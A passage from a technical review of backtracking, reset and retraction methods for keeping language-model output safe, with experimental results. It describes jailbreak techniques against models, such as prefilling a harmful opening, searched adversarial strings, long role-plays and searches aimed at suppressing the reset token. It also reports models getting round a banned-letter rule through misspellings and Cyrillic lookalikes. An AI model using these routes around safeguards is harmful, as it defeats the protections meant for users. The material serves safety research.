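| 0.3 | 3,911 | 46.1% | 30.6% | 23.3% | 0.001 s | 1.8 s |
| 0.5 | 3,602 | 43.9% | 30.8% | 25.4% | 0.002 s | 2.0 s |
| 0.7 | 4,291 | 38.9% | 39.4% | 21.7% | 0.001 s | 1.1 s |

The system accepted tokens when the check timed out, so between 35% and 45% of the accepted tokens were unverified when accepted. Most timeouts occurred in the middle of expressions. After "arr[i", for example, the index could still become "i + 1", "i * 2" or another variable name that begins with i, and the solver has to check all of these. Once the statement is complete, only one possibility remains and the check is fast. Maghera and colleagues therefore suggest checking at the end of each statement, where the length of the program matters little.

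The experiment provides more evidence about speed than about safety. To show that the rules work, the researchers removed the line "assert(arr)", which stops a program if arr is NULL, from one output. The system then prevented the model from writing code that reads from the array. But the paper doesn't report how many of the 77 programs the model finished, or how many did what the task required. The system has no full model of memory, so it can't guarantee memory safety in general.

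### Why arrays were easy to repair and pointers were not

The system could usually recover when the model wrote code that used an unchecked array. In "arr[0]", the dangerous step is the opening bracket. When the solver rejects the bracket, the text ends in "arr", which is harmless and can continue as "arr == NULL", the missing check.

C also lets a program read from the same address by writing "*arr". By the time the solver rejects "arr", the star before it is already in the text, and whatever follows the star must be an address that the program can safely read. Maghera and colleagues found that the program then failed "in almost all cases". Removing the star as well would let the model write the check first, but their system could not do this.

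The two expressions mean the same thing and break the same rule. They differ only in whether the model commits itself before or after the checker has something to reject. An answer that opens with "Sure, Ms Lee's home number is" resembles the star, because the model commits itself before it writes the digits.

Maghera and colleagues say that the lack of backtracking "severely limited" their system, and speculative checking makes the problem worse. Suppose the solver verifies the first 200 tokens, times out on the next eleven and rejects token 212. Any of the last twelve tokens could be the mistake. If the mistake came before token 212, every replacement for that token will fail too. Such repeated attempts may partly explain why around four in ten checks ended in rejection, although the paper doesn't count them separately. Rechecking the eleven prefixes in between is unlikely to help, because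 the solver has just timed out on them.

The obvious remedy is to go back to token 200. The solver has shown that the first 200 tokens can still be completed into a program without these errors, and going back discards at most twelve tokens. An exact checker can therefore be used to decide how far to back up, but this may not be enough, because the model could make the same mistake again or be stuck for the same reason as in the "const" example. Maghera and colleagues propose this kind of backtracking as future work, so there are no results for it yet.

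### From formal rules to harmful language

These checkers work because someone could define what makes a program correct. Harm in ordinary language has no such definition, and a text can satisfy every formal rule and still be harmful. AGDecode would accept a C program that checks its pointers, even if the program deletes a user's files. When only the grammar was enforced, CodeLlama-7B once began its answer to the rewriting task with "Here is an equivalent refactored version of the program", and the checker accepted this as a series of function calls. The full rule blocks the sentence because it isn't equivalent to the original formula, but a checker for harm would have no original formula to compare an answer with.

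What the model tends to write also matters. In the TypeScript experiments, the first token drawn nearly always passed, so the checker mostly corrected slips in programs the model was already writing properly. An attacker's prompt instead steers the model toward what the safety rule forbids. This is closer to the conflict over "const", except that ordinary language offers far more ways around a blocked word.

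A solver also reports when it has failed to reach an answer, so the program can wait, reject the token or check again later. A harm classifier gives a low score both to harmless text and to harmful instructions it fails to detect. A low score after 200 tokens therefore doesn't prove that those tokens have a safe continuation, so a program that checks for harm has no verified point to return to.

Exact checkers can still enforce the formal parts of a safety rule. If the clinic's assistant can send text messages, a grammar can restrict the recipient to numbers on an approved list. But the body of the message is free text, so the grammar would not prevent the assistant from including Ms Lee's number there.

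## Experiments with backtracking during decoding

Several groups have used an outside program to make a language model back up without retraining it, using either exact checkers or small trained ones. Nearly all their experiments measure whether text has the right form or whether code works. Among the methods below, only value-filtered decoding has results on harmful answers, and it blocks risky tokens in advance instead of backing up.

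### Retreats of a fixed length

Botta and colleagues tested the procedure described earlier. After a rejection, it erases a fixed number of tokens and replaces them with the model's most probable ones, and it can do this up to a set number of times. In the first task, a model had to complete strings of 32 round and square brackets, in which "[()]" is correct and "([)]" is not. They trained a small language model on strings with about four times as many round brackets as square ones, and it learned to complete such strings without errors. They then gave it prompts of 25 to 31 brackets that were mostly square, and it completed about 94% of them correctly.

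To study the failures, they returned the model to the point just before its first wrong bracket. From there it finished the string correctly 33.1% of the time. Erasing the last bracket before continuing raised this to 36.6%, erasing the last four raised it to 59.1%, and erasing the last eight raised it to 79.0%. So the problem often began well before the first wrong bracket. But the prompts filled at least 25 of the 32 positions, so the model had written at most seven brackets before going wrong, and erasing eight always removed part of the prompt. A chatbot can't rewrite its user's request, so it couldn't achieve some of this gain.

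In that test, the researchers told the program where to back up. They then trained a single-layer checker to decide this from the language model's internal state after each token. The checker classified 93% of held-out strings correctly. Starting from the same difficult points, the program produced 60.4% correct strings when it backed up once by six tokens, 92.1% when it backed up four times by six tokens, and 51.8% when it backed up four times by only two.

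A fairer test used 10,000 new prompts with mostly square brackets, including those the model could already handle. Four retreats of four tokens reduced errors by about a quarter, from 240 to 179. This improvement depended on filling the erased positions with the most probable tokens. When the program sampled tokens for those positions in the ordinary way, it made 246 errors, no better than without a checker. In all 225 of the remaining errors that Botta and colleagues examined, the program had used up its retreats.

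### Python test cases and their error bars

The second task was closer to real use. CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model for code, had to write eight test cases for a Python function that adds an item to the end of a list. The score was the number of different correct test cases divided by the number requested, which was 800 per run. Botta and colleagues repeated each experiment five times:

| Method | Score | Standard error |
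|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary sampling settings | 0.660 | 0.042 |
| Random checker, 4 retreats of 4 tokens | 0.663 | 0.027 |
| Trained checker, 4 retreats of 4 tokens | 0.714 | 0.011 |
| Exact checker, 4 retreats of 4 tokens | 0.719 | 0.022 |

The trained checker beat ordinary sampling by 0.054, with a standard error of about 0.043, and the random checker by 0.051, with a standard error of about 0.029. The standard error estimates how much a difference would vary if the researchers ran the whole experiment again. Researchers usually want a difference of at least two standard errors, and neither reaches that. The researchers also picked the trained checker's settings from several they tried, which tends to inflate its measured performance.

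The evidence for backtracking is clearer in other comparisons. At a higher temperature and without the usual cut-off for improbable tokens, ordinary sampling scored 0.269 and backtracking scored 0.440, a difference of nearly five standard errors. Backtracking also raised the score from 0.606 to 0.710 when the function had a misleading name, such as "add". It seems to help most when the model is more likely to make mistakes. Backtracking needed only about 3% more calls to the model than the best ordinary settings.

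The exact checker scored barely higher than the trained one, so a better checker would not have raised the score much. Erasing ten tokens per backtrack instead of four didn't help either, and gave a score of 0.622 with the trained checker. Botta and colleagues suspect that CodeLlama limited the score, since it can make a new mistake each time it replaces an erased token.

### Random retreats guided by a value function

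VGB, the random walk that Rohatgi and colleagues proposed, has no fixed retreat length. For their experiments, they changed VGB to return the first complete text it reached, which saves time but can bias the results.

The first experiment returned to the task of writing texts from the letters a, b and c without using c. This time, networks trained on between 500 and 10,000 sample texts estimated the values. VGB and a version that only moves forward both had an exact check at the end, so every text was acceptable. VGB's texts came closer to fair sampling, and its advantage grew as the texts lengthened from five letters to ten. With plenty of training data, the number of steps VGB took grew roughly with the square of the length, as the theory predicts, but with little data it could grow considerably faster.

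Another artificial task tested estimates that lag behind the text. The model wrote zeros and ones in blocks, and the last digit of each block showed whether the rest of the block was acceptable. During training, the networks learned to recognise a bad block from its last digit long before they learned to recognise it one digit earlier. VGB could use this late signal to go back, and it found acceptable texts faster than the forward-only program, even in actual running time.

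On bracket strings, the researchers used a model trained mostly on square brackets and asked it to finish a string whose first 16 brackets were all round. There was no exact check at the end. They drew 3,000 completions with each method:

| Method | Correct | Different correct strings | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Value estimates, forward only | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
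| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |

Backtracking raised accuracy from 58.0% to 93.2% without reducing variety, but took 23 times as many steps. The version with momentum tends to keep moving in the same direction, which avoids much of the wandering. The last method never backtracks, and instead draws eight candidates for each token and keeps the one with the highest estimated value. It was more accurate than VGB with about a third of the steps, but it kept writing the same 18 correct strings. This may be a good tradeoff for a safety system that needs only one acceptable answer.

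On all 12 unusual beginnings, VGB's correct strings came closer to the proportions of fair sampling than the forward-only program's did. If an exact final check is available, another alternative is to write whole strings until one passes, which samples fairly by design. Retrying this way took about 604 steps on average, compared with 416 for VGB, though it took fewer steps than VGB on two of the 12 beginnings. The gap should widen for longer texts.

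Rohatgi and colleagues also had a small general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, write Python test cases. The final check was exact here too, so they measured only how closely the correct test cases matched fair sampling. The error in the distribution of list lengths was 69.8 for VGB and 92.2 for the forward-only program, a difference of about two standard errors. The two programs were nearly equal in the variety of test cases and the types of object in them. In one exploratory experiment, VGB lost its accuracy advantage when its checker, the value network, used the model's internal state at only the latest token instead of the average over all tokens.

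### Choosing how far to back up after an error

Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024), in *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, point out that several known methods differ only in how far they go back after an error. Masking removes only the token that caused the error. ASAp returns to the beginning after every error, removes the failed text from the model's distribution and samples again. It samples fairly, but if there are many different errors, it has to discover them one by one.

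Their own method, AprAD, usually stops somewhere in between. After an error, it removes the failed text from the distribution and recalculates the probability of each token in that text. It then goes through the tokens from the start. It keeps a token if its probability has not fallen. Otherwise, it keeps the token with a probability equal to the new value divided by the old one. At the first token it rejects, it cuts the text and draws a replacement from the tokens that have become more probable.

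Suppose the model writes two letters, each A or B with equal probability, and the only forbidden text is AA. Fair sampling gives AB, BA and BB a probability of 1/3 each. Forbidding AA lowers the probability of starting with A from 1/2 to 1/3, so when the model writes AA, AprAD keeps the first A with probability 2/3 and writes AB. Otherwise, it changes the first letter to B and continues.

| Text | Masking | AprAD | Fair sampling |
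|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 1/2 | 5/12 | 1/3 |
| BA | 1/4 | 7/24 | 1/3 |
| BB | 1/4 | 7/24 | 1/3 |

Some distortion remains because AprAD reconsiders earlier tokens only after an error. When the model happens to write AB directly, the program accepts it.

Melcer and colleagues tested the methods on writing without a given vowel. They gave Mistral-7B-Instruct 25 prompts, such as one asking it to explain, without using the letter "i", how to tie a tie. Four AI researchers, who didn't know which method had produced which text, rated the quality from 1 to 5. They also rated from 1 to 3 how well each text followed the intent of the rule, with an automatic 1 for any text that contained the banned letter.

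| Method | Quality | Intent | Model calls per token of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 4.68 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Masking | 3.56 | 2.32 | 1.0 |
| AprAD | 4.52 | 2.84 | 4.2 |
| ASAp | 1.72 | 2.36 | 321 |

ASAp scored badly because it usually reached the limit of 2,000 calls after a few words. With masking, the model often got past the rule by misspelling forbidden words. It wrote "unches" for "inches", and in other texts it dropped letters or replaced them with lookalike Cyrillic ones. This resembles the clinic's assistant spelling out a phone number after a filter has blocked the digits. Backing up further made these misspellings less common, because the model could choose a different word before starting the forbidden one.

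Rohatgi and colleagues found something similar when Qwen2.5-0.5B had to write 32 tokens without the letter "e". The model alone succeeded in 6 of 10,000 attempts. Masking produced words such as "hamburgars". GPT-4o-mini generally rated VGB's texts as more coherent than the masked ones, even though VGB in this test used a simple formula based on the number of tokens left instead of a trained value function.

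AprAD also did well on code. Melcer and colleagues built a checker that looks for invented function and variable names in unfinished Python programs. In the 233 tasks where the methods gave different results, the 15-billion-parameter model StarCoder2 passed the tests on its first attempt 21.4% of the time without a checker and 22.1% with masking. AprAD raised this to 25.9% and ASAp to 26.1%, but ASAp used 1.56 calls per token, compared with 1.08 for AprAD. Over the whole benchmark, AprAD raised the pass rate only from 30.6% to 31.6%, because most programs never triggered the checker.

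*AdapTrack* (2025) also adapts its backtracking to how much probability the checker has ruled out. If the model put 99% of its probability on a forbidden token, the prefix was probably a poor one to continue, whereas losing a token with a probability of 1% changes little. The largest relative improvements that *AdapTrack* reports over masking are 360.87% on artificial tasks that involve calling library functions, 38.93% on similar tasks from real code, and 7.84% and 6.42% on the general programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP. Typical gains are smaller, and the artificial tasks concentrate on the problem that the method is meant to solve.

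Both methods would have trouble with the answer that begins "Sure, Ms Lee's home number is". Each failed wording accounts for only a small part of the probability of "Sure", so a program like AprAD will usually keep that word after a failure and cut the text at a later word. The probability of "Sure" falls substantially only after the program has ruled out many wordings.

### Predicting harm instead of backing up

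Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, try to avoid the bad opening. They train a small network to predict, from the model's internal state, how likely the finished answer is to be safe. The program draws several candidates for the next token and accepts the first whose predicted likelihood of a safe answer is above a threshold. If none passes, it takes the candidate with the highest likelihood. It never removes an accepted token.

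In the clinic example, 99% of answers that begin with "Sure" reveal the number, so "Sure" has a value of 0.01. "Sorry" has a value of 1. An accurate filter with a threshold of 0.3 would reject "Sure" before the model had written anything private. But the model proposes "Sorry" only 10% of the time, so in about 12% of attempts all 20 candidates would be "Sure", and the program would have to accept it.

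The threshold also limits how often the filter interferes with answers that would have been safe anyway. If the predictions are exact, p is the probability that the model answers a prompt safely, and c is the threshold, the filter disturbs at most this share of the safe answers:

c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p.

For p = 0.9 and c = 0.3, this is about 5%. For p = 0.5 it is 43%, so the limit is much weaker on prompts that often lead to unsafe answers. Because real predictions contain errors, Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold using a separate collection of safe answers, so that the filter affects no more than a chosen share of them.

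The experiments tested the filter on three public collections of prompts. One comparison was with controlled decoding, which makes tokens with higher predicted safety more probable but doesn't exclude any. Controlled decoding was run at its mildest setting to match the filter's threshold.

| Prompts | Harmless, model alone | Harmless, controlled decoding | Harmless, filter | Limit on safe answers disturbed |
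|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 65% |

The filter removed between about half and three quarters of the harmful answers. To achieve this, the researchers allowed it to change a large share of the safe answers, and in their tests it came close to that limit. A changed answer isn't necessarily worse, because blocking a single token counts as a change. On answers that were already safe, they found no significant loss of helpfulness or similarity to the original, while controlled decoding and two other methods caused losses. Stricter limits preserve more of the original answers but generally make the filter less safe.

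The language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both labelled the training examples as safe or unsafe and judged the final answers. If it consistently labels some kind of harmful text as safe, the filter will learn the same error, and the results won't reveal it. The prompts also came from fixed collections, so the results don't measure how well the filter would withstand an attacker who keeps rewording a request until it works.

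If the predictions were exact, the filter would never need to back up from a prefix it had accepted, because at least one next token would always be as safe as the prefix. A trained network's estimates don't guarantee this, and even when such a token exists, the few candidates the program draws may not include it. Backing up several tokens might help in these cases, but the filter instead accepts the least bad candidate and continues.

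## Experiments with models trained to retract unsafe text

In the experiments above, an outside program decided when to go back, but a model can also learn to decide this itself. Researchers add a "delete" token to the vocabulary and train the model to produce it after a mistake. A simple program then carries out the deletion. No separate checker has to run during generation, but the model has to catch its own errors.

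### A backspace key

*SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) added a backspace token because small errors accumulate in long texts. A model that picks a wrong token 1% of the time gets through 200 tokens without an error only about 13% of the time. After an error, the text may no longer resemble anything in the training data, so the model has had little training in how to continue it.

Cundy and Ermon inserted random tokens, each followed by a backspace, into some of the training texts. They also changed the training objective to penalise the model more heavily for drifting into unfamiliar text. During generation, a backspace restores the model's stored intermediate results to their state before the deleted token, so that token has no influence on what follows. This takes almost no extra time.

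Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, solved more arithmetic problems when trained with this method than with ordinary training. Given partial solutions with wrong digits, it deleted the digits in all four published examples, though it didn't always reach the right answer afterwards. On web text, the method raised a score for similarity to human writing from 0.85 to 0.91. Adding the backspace without the new training objective gave 0.84, so the backspace alone didn't help there.

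Later work suggests that models use a backspace token mainly to correct slips. *Reviser* (2026) describes models that can move a cursor and delete text. Of their 68,526 deletions, all but 15 removed the token they had just typed. To remove a harmful paragraph one token at a time, a model would need to choose backspace a hundred times or more in a row.

### Safety training that fades after the first few tokens

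A model will retract harmful text only if its training makes it stop partway through. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary safety training does little to teach this. They ran harmful answers through safety-trained chat models and their base models, and compared the next-token probabilities at each position. The two differed strongly over the first few tokens and much less after that.

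Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Its base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but only to 2.1% when researchers made it begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model can therefore nearly pass a test of harmful requests just by learning to begin with a refusal. This protection is also easy to weaken. When researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote a harmful answer 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens.

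Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example answers don't start giving harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and receives a score for each. A model that always opens with a refusal almost never begins a harmful answer, so training almost never penalises it for continuing one.

To supply the missing examples, they took 256 harmful requests with harmful answers, cut half of the answers off after 1 to 100 tokens, and trained the model to continue with a refusal. For the other half, they trained it to refuse immediately. They mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model helpful. After this training, the model gave a harmful answer only 2.8% of the time when supplied with five harmful tokens, and 4.5% of the time when supplied with 40. Its win rate against an older model in a comparison of helpfulness fell slightly,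 from 51.8% to 49.5%.

This model stops and refuses, but it doesn't retract the harmful opening, which remains in front of the refusal. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that the effect of standard preference training still decays after the opening, and that training in stages made the effect 2.7 times as strong between tokens 20 and 100.

### Starting over with a reset token

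Zhang and colleagues combined the two ideas in models that can produce a special reset token. When a model produces this token, a program discards everything the model has already written in that answer and keeps only what follows. They reasoned that it may be easier for a model to recognise harmful text after writing some of it than to prevent every harmful answer in advance.

The training data consisted of pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. Of these pairs, 12,260 came from a collection of general conversations and 1,367 were about safety. Zhang and colleagues used a classifier, Llama Guard 2, to keep only the safety pairs in which the better answer was safe and the worse one unsafe, which removed about 90% of the original safety collection. They also tried equal amounts of general and safety data, but this made the models much less helpful without making them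 meaningfully safer.

The researchers first trained the model by imitation. They cut each unsafe answer at random points until Llama Guard 2 classified the beginning as unsafe, then trained the model to follow this beginning with a reset and the safe answer. They left the unsafe beginning out of the training objective, so the model was trained to reset after harmful text but not to write it.

They then used direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of a preferred text relative to a rejected one. In one kind of pair, the preferred text was an unsafe beginning, a reset and a safe answer, and the rejected text was the complete unsafe answer. In the other kind, the preferred text was a safe answer, and the rejected text was a safe beginning, a reset and an unsafe answer.

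The researchers tested the models on 1,033 harmful prompts, taking the most probable token at each step, and Llama Guard 2 judged the answers:

| Model and training | Unsafe, no reset token | Unsafe, with reset token | Prompts on which the model reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, imitation only | 10.6% | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, both stages | 10.8% | 6.1% | 60.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, imitation only | 5.3% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
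| Llama-3-8B, both stages | 5.2% | 1.5% | 49.9% |

In the paper's abstract, the baseline for Llama is different, at 6.1%, and the new model is described as four times as safe. The results table has 5.3% after imitation and 5.2% after both stages, and the mismatch remains in the version Zhang and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2025. The 6.1% probably got into the abstract by mistake, since it is the table's result for Gemma with resets. With the table's figures, Llama became about three and a half times as safe.

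Imitation alone hardly helped because the models almost never used the reset token. After both training stages, they used it too often. Llama without resets gave unsafe answers to about 5% of the prompts, but the trained model reset on half of all the prompts, so most of these resets were probably unnecessary. In one example, the model wrote that it wasn't the best person to write a tutorial on fake news, then reset and refused again.

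The preference pairs may explain this. In every pair that discouraged a reset, the text after the reset was unsafe, so the model could learn to avoid the unsafe answer without learning to avoid the reset. Zhang and colleagues say that, for simplicity, they left out pairs in which a reset leads from one safe answer to another.

### What the resets cost

On the harmful prompts, resets delayed the first kept token by about one second on average and reduced useful tokens per second by about 12%. Subtracting 5 from the reset token's score before softmax, which divides its odds by about 150, removed most of both effects while keeping safety at a similar level. Subtracting 20 doubled the share of unsafe answers. On ordinary prompts the models almost never reset, so throughput hardly changed. A score for helpfulness in conversation rose from 6.68 to 7.12 for Llama and fell from 5.20 to 4.96 for Gemma.

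The one-second delay is too short for a system that must never show users text it later retracts. A reset can come at any point and discards the whole answer, so such a system would have to wait until the answer is complete.

Resets helped more when the model sampled at temperature 1. Llama's rate of unsafe answers rose to 14.4% without resets but only to 2.8% with them. If a user asked for ten answers to each prompt, at least one was unsafe for 66% of prompts without resets and 16% with them. For Gemma, the figures were over 80% and 39%. Zhang and colleagues call these levels "far from user expectations of safety".

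They also tested four kinds of attack. The first supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the second added a string found by automatic search to the prompt, and the third wrapped the request in a long role-play. The fourth used a longer search to find strings that would also keep the reset token unlikely at every position.

| Attack | Gemma, no resets | Gemma, resets | Llama, no resets | Llama, resets |
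|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied beginning | 50.4% | 11.6% | 85.0% | 2.6% |
| Searched string | 77.0% | 32.0% | 62.5% | 16.5% |
| Long role-play | 82.0% | 60.0% | 84.0% | 37.0% |
| Search aimed at the reset token | 82.0% | 27.5% | 73.0% | 21.0% |

The figures are the shares of attacks that produced a harmful answer. Resets lowered the share in every case. The search aimed at the reset token did little better than the ordinary search against Llama and slightly worse against Gemma. Long role-plays were the most effective attack on both models, possibly because they looked least like the training prompts.

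The role-play results also show that a model can still give a harmful answer after starting over, with the attacker's prompt still in place. Llama reset on 84.5% of these prompts, but 37% of the attacks succeeded. Even if every answer without a reset was harmful, those answers would account for only 15.5% of the attacks, so at least 21.5% got a harmful answer after a reset.

### Rewriting only the harmful passage

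In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to replace a bad passage in a long answer, such as an offensive comment in several pages of correct code, without starting over. The model writes a backtrack token, copies the bad passage to identify what it is replacing, writes a replacement token followed by the new wording, and then continues the answer.

Each policy, such as one against racism or sexism, has its own pair of tokens. An operator can make each kind of correction more or less likely by adjusting the token's score. For example, a medical researcher could switch off a rule against giving medical information.

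Gemma 2 27B wrote the 128,000 training examples, including the harmful passages and their corrections. For the test, Sel and colleagues gave the model being tested 100 answers that began helpfully and then started on a harmful passage, and Gemini 2.0 judged whether it went on to write something harmful. Gemma 2 9B did so in 52% of cases with ordinary instruction training, 45% with resets and 9% with BSAFE.

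This comparison probably makes BSAFE look better than it is, because the test answers have the same structure as its training data, in which helpful text turns harmful partway through. Zhang and colleagues trained their resets on answers to requests that were mostly harmful from the start. Sel and colleagues also attribute the reset method in their test to Qi and colleagues, whose models refuse without resetting, so it isn't clear what they compared BSAFE with.

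BSAFE left scores on two mathematics benchmarks almost unchanged, but those scores did not reflect a serious loss of quality. In a follow-up paper, many of the same researchers trained a model on BSAFE's kind of data and compared its answers to chat prompts with those of an ordinary instruction-tuned model. A stronger model rated the ordinary model's answers better 71.8% of the time. The model trained on BSAFE's kind of data had learned to write like its generated training answers, which were generic and of lower quality.

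### Deleting a chosen number of tokens

That follow-up, *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026), changes the data, the command and the training method. The new data, BSAFE+, starts with good answers written by the model itself. Another prompt is used to add a harmful passage at a random point where it fits the context. Because the original answer is known, the point to return to and a suitable continuation in the model's own style are also known. The chat answers of the model trained on this data won 49.4% of comparisons against the ordinary model.

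The new command is shorter because the model no longer has to copy the harmful passage, which saved about 73 tokens per correction compared with BSAFE. Instead, the model names the type of violation and then produces a token that means "backtrack by X tokens". A program then removes the X tokens before the command from the output.

After imitation training on 300,000 examples, the model goes through reinforcement learning, and the whole method is called RLBF. The model writes its own answers, and a critic, which is another language model, looks for violations and marks where they are. The answer then receives one of these rewards:

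| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe answer without backtracking | +1.0 |
| Wrote a violation and didn't backtrack | −1.0 |
| Backtracked over text without a violation | −0.5 |
| Backtracked over a violation, and the result was safe, coherent and useful | +1.0 |
| Backtracked over a violation, but the result failed on one of these points | −0.2 |

These rewards determine how likely a violation must be before the model should retract. Let q be the probability that the critic will find a violation in the latest passage, and assume that the rest of the answer is fine and any correction succeeds. Backtracking then earns q − 0.5(1 − q) on average, and continuing earns (1 − q) − q, so backtracking is better only if q is above 3/7, or about 43%. If corrections always failed, the threshold would be 65%. A model that maximized its expected reward would leave a passage with a 30%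 chance of being harmful in place. Developers who consider misses much worse than false alarms would need a larger penalty for violations or a smaller one for unneeded retractions.

A corrected violation also receives the same reward as a clean answer. This makes sense if users never see the deleted text, but it doesn't discourage the model from writing harmful passages that it can reliably retract.

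### What reinforcement learning added

Sel and colleagues tested RLBF on five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using harmful prompts from LMSYS, a collection of conversations with chatbots. In a second test, they inserted harmful text partway through the answers. Circuit breakers, one of the methods in the comparison, disrupt a model's internal activity when it is about to write something harmful. The table gives the range of harmful results across the five models:

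| Method | Harmful prompts | Harmful text inserted mid-answer |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction training | 24–28% | 68–81% |
| Reinforcement learning without backtracking | 22–25% | 61–72% |
| Circuit breakers | 17–21% | 13–18% |
| BSAFE+ (imitation only) | 14–17% | 3–6% |
| RLBF | 1–2% | 3–7% |

BSAFE+ did better when the researchers inserted the harmful text than when the model produced it in response to a prompt, because its training examples all contained inserted passages. Reinforcement learning made no clear difference on inserted text, but it removed most of the remaining harm on ordinary harmful prompts, where the model has to retract its own text.

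To find out how much of the reduction in harmful answers came from retraction, Sel and colleagues prevented a trained model from producing the backtracking tokens. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1% to 18%, compared with 24% for the instruction-tuned model. When they blocked backtracking only in the middle of answers, the rate rose to 7%. The model therefore depends heavily on retraction, including retraction after the opening. The 18% doesn't show what the same training effort would achieve without a retraction command, because this model had learned to rely on one. Training without backtracking gave 22% in the same comparison.

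The critic had correctly identified about 98% of cases in a set of 100 prompts and answers that the researchers wrote by hand. They describe 43 of these as high severity, 38 as medium and 19 as low, so the set apparently contained no harmless answers. If so, the test measured how often the critic missed harmful answers, but not how often it flagged harmless ones. When the researchers repeated the training with a weaker critic that scored 82.0% on this set, harmful answers to the LMSYS prompts rose only to between 2% and 4%. Occasional errors by the critic seem to do little damage, perhaps because they average out over many examples, but consistent errors about one kind of harm would not average out.

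Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. Gemma 2 9B went from 70.6% to 70.7% on general knowledge, from 66.4% to 66.3% on school mathematics and from 35.4% to 35.6% on harder mathematics. Llama 3 8B's scores changed similarly little. But BSAFE had also passed tests of this kind while its chat answers got much worse. The chat comparison in the follow-up used BSAFE+, before reinforcement learning. The paper also doesn't report how often the final model retracts harmless text or refuses harmless requests.

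RLBF also did well against automatically searched prompts, which succeeded less than 5% of the time even when the search tried to suppress the backtracking tokens. These figures are hard to interpret because the four rates given for the model without RLBF exactly match those that Qi and colleagues published for Llama-2-7B-Chat, while the paper's other experiments use Gemma 2 and Llama 3. If the models with and without RLBF had different base models, comparing them doesn't measure the effect of the training.

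### How this differs from a solver's backtracking

A solver that takes back a value restores the earlier state and tries another value. Cundy and Ermon's backspace is the only method described here that restores the earlier state. With resets and RLBF, a program removes the retracted text from what the user receives, but that text stays in the model's input and influences every later token.

Zhang and colleagues keep the retracted text in the model's input because it can help the model write a safer answer. Since it changes the input, a model that always picks the most probable token, as theirs did in the main tests, won't necessarily generate the same text again. But unlike a solver's learned clause, which rules out a failure, the retracted text only changes the probabilities, and it could also draw the model back towards the harmful subject.

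Sel and colleagues justify RLBF's design by its efficiency. The model keeps generating from left to right, and a program that holds back a small amount of text can make corrections almost in real time. But Cundy and Ermon found that restoring the state adds very little overhead, so speed during generation is a weak argument by itself. Simpler training is probably a better argument, because an answer that includes its own retractions is an ordinary sequence of tokens, while Cundy and Ermon had to process their data specially so that deleted tokens would have no influence.

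The methods also differ in how far back they go. A solver with backjumping calculates the distance from recorded causes. A reset always returns to the beginning, which removes the cause wherever it was in the answer but also deletes any good text. A model trained with RLBF estimates the distance. In RLBF's imitation data, the cause is always close to the harmful passage, because the researchers inserted that passage into a good answer. A model that learns from this data to go back only a short way may, in the clinic example, delete only the phone number and keep the "Sure" that led to it. Reinforcement learning can correct this if the critic judges the result to be unsafe or incoherent.

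None of these models searches the alternatives systematically. Zhang and colleagues designed theirs to reset at most once per answer, partly because a single reset fits existing training methods, whereas unlimited deletions would turn writing into a decision process that those methods may not handle. Their other reason was that answers after a reset were almost always safe, although the role-play attacks are an exception. After backtracking, RLBF continues with whatever the model writes next. If that is harmful too, nothing forces the model to try again, and unlike a solver, it can't report that it has run out of options.

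### How much the results prove

Because the same network writes the text and decides whether to retract it, a prompt that misleads the model about what it is writing can also prevent the retraction. In one example that Zhang and colleagues published, the model wrote a threatening letter to an actor and never reset.

Some evidence suggests that models encode more information about harm than they use while writing. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signals distinguish harmful answers more clearly as the answers get longer. But the signal was clear mainly when the researchers inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn, and it was much weaker at the ordinary tokens of the answer. A model deciding mid-sentence whether to retract text may be relying on the weaker signal.

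Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard 2 to select the training pairs, find the unsafe beginnings and judge the final answers. As with value-filtered decoding, the model can therefore inherit the classifier's errors without the results showing them. Sel and colleagues don't name the judge that scored RLBF's results, so readers can't tell whether it makes the same errors as the critic. Finding such errors would require an independent judge, preferably a human.

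Resets gave weaker results in a test by another group. *MetaDefense* (2025), which proposes a competing method, applied resets to Qwen-2.5-3B and then fine-tuned the model on data that was 10% harmful. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time with direct requests, but between 43% and 64% with prompt templates that were not used in training. This test is harsher than the original ones because the fine-tuning itself weakens safety.

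All the models trained to reset or backtrack in these safety experiments have at most 9 billion parameters. Larger models may recognise harm better, but they may also write harmful text that is harder to recognise, and these experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

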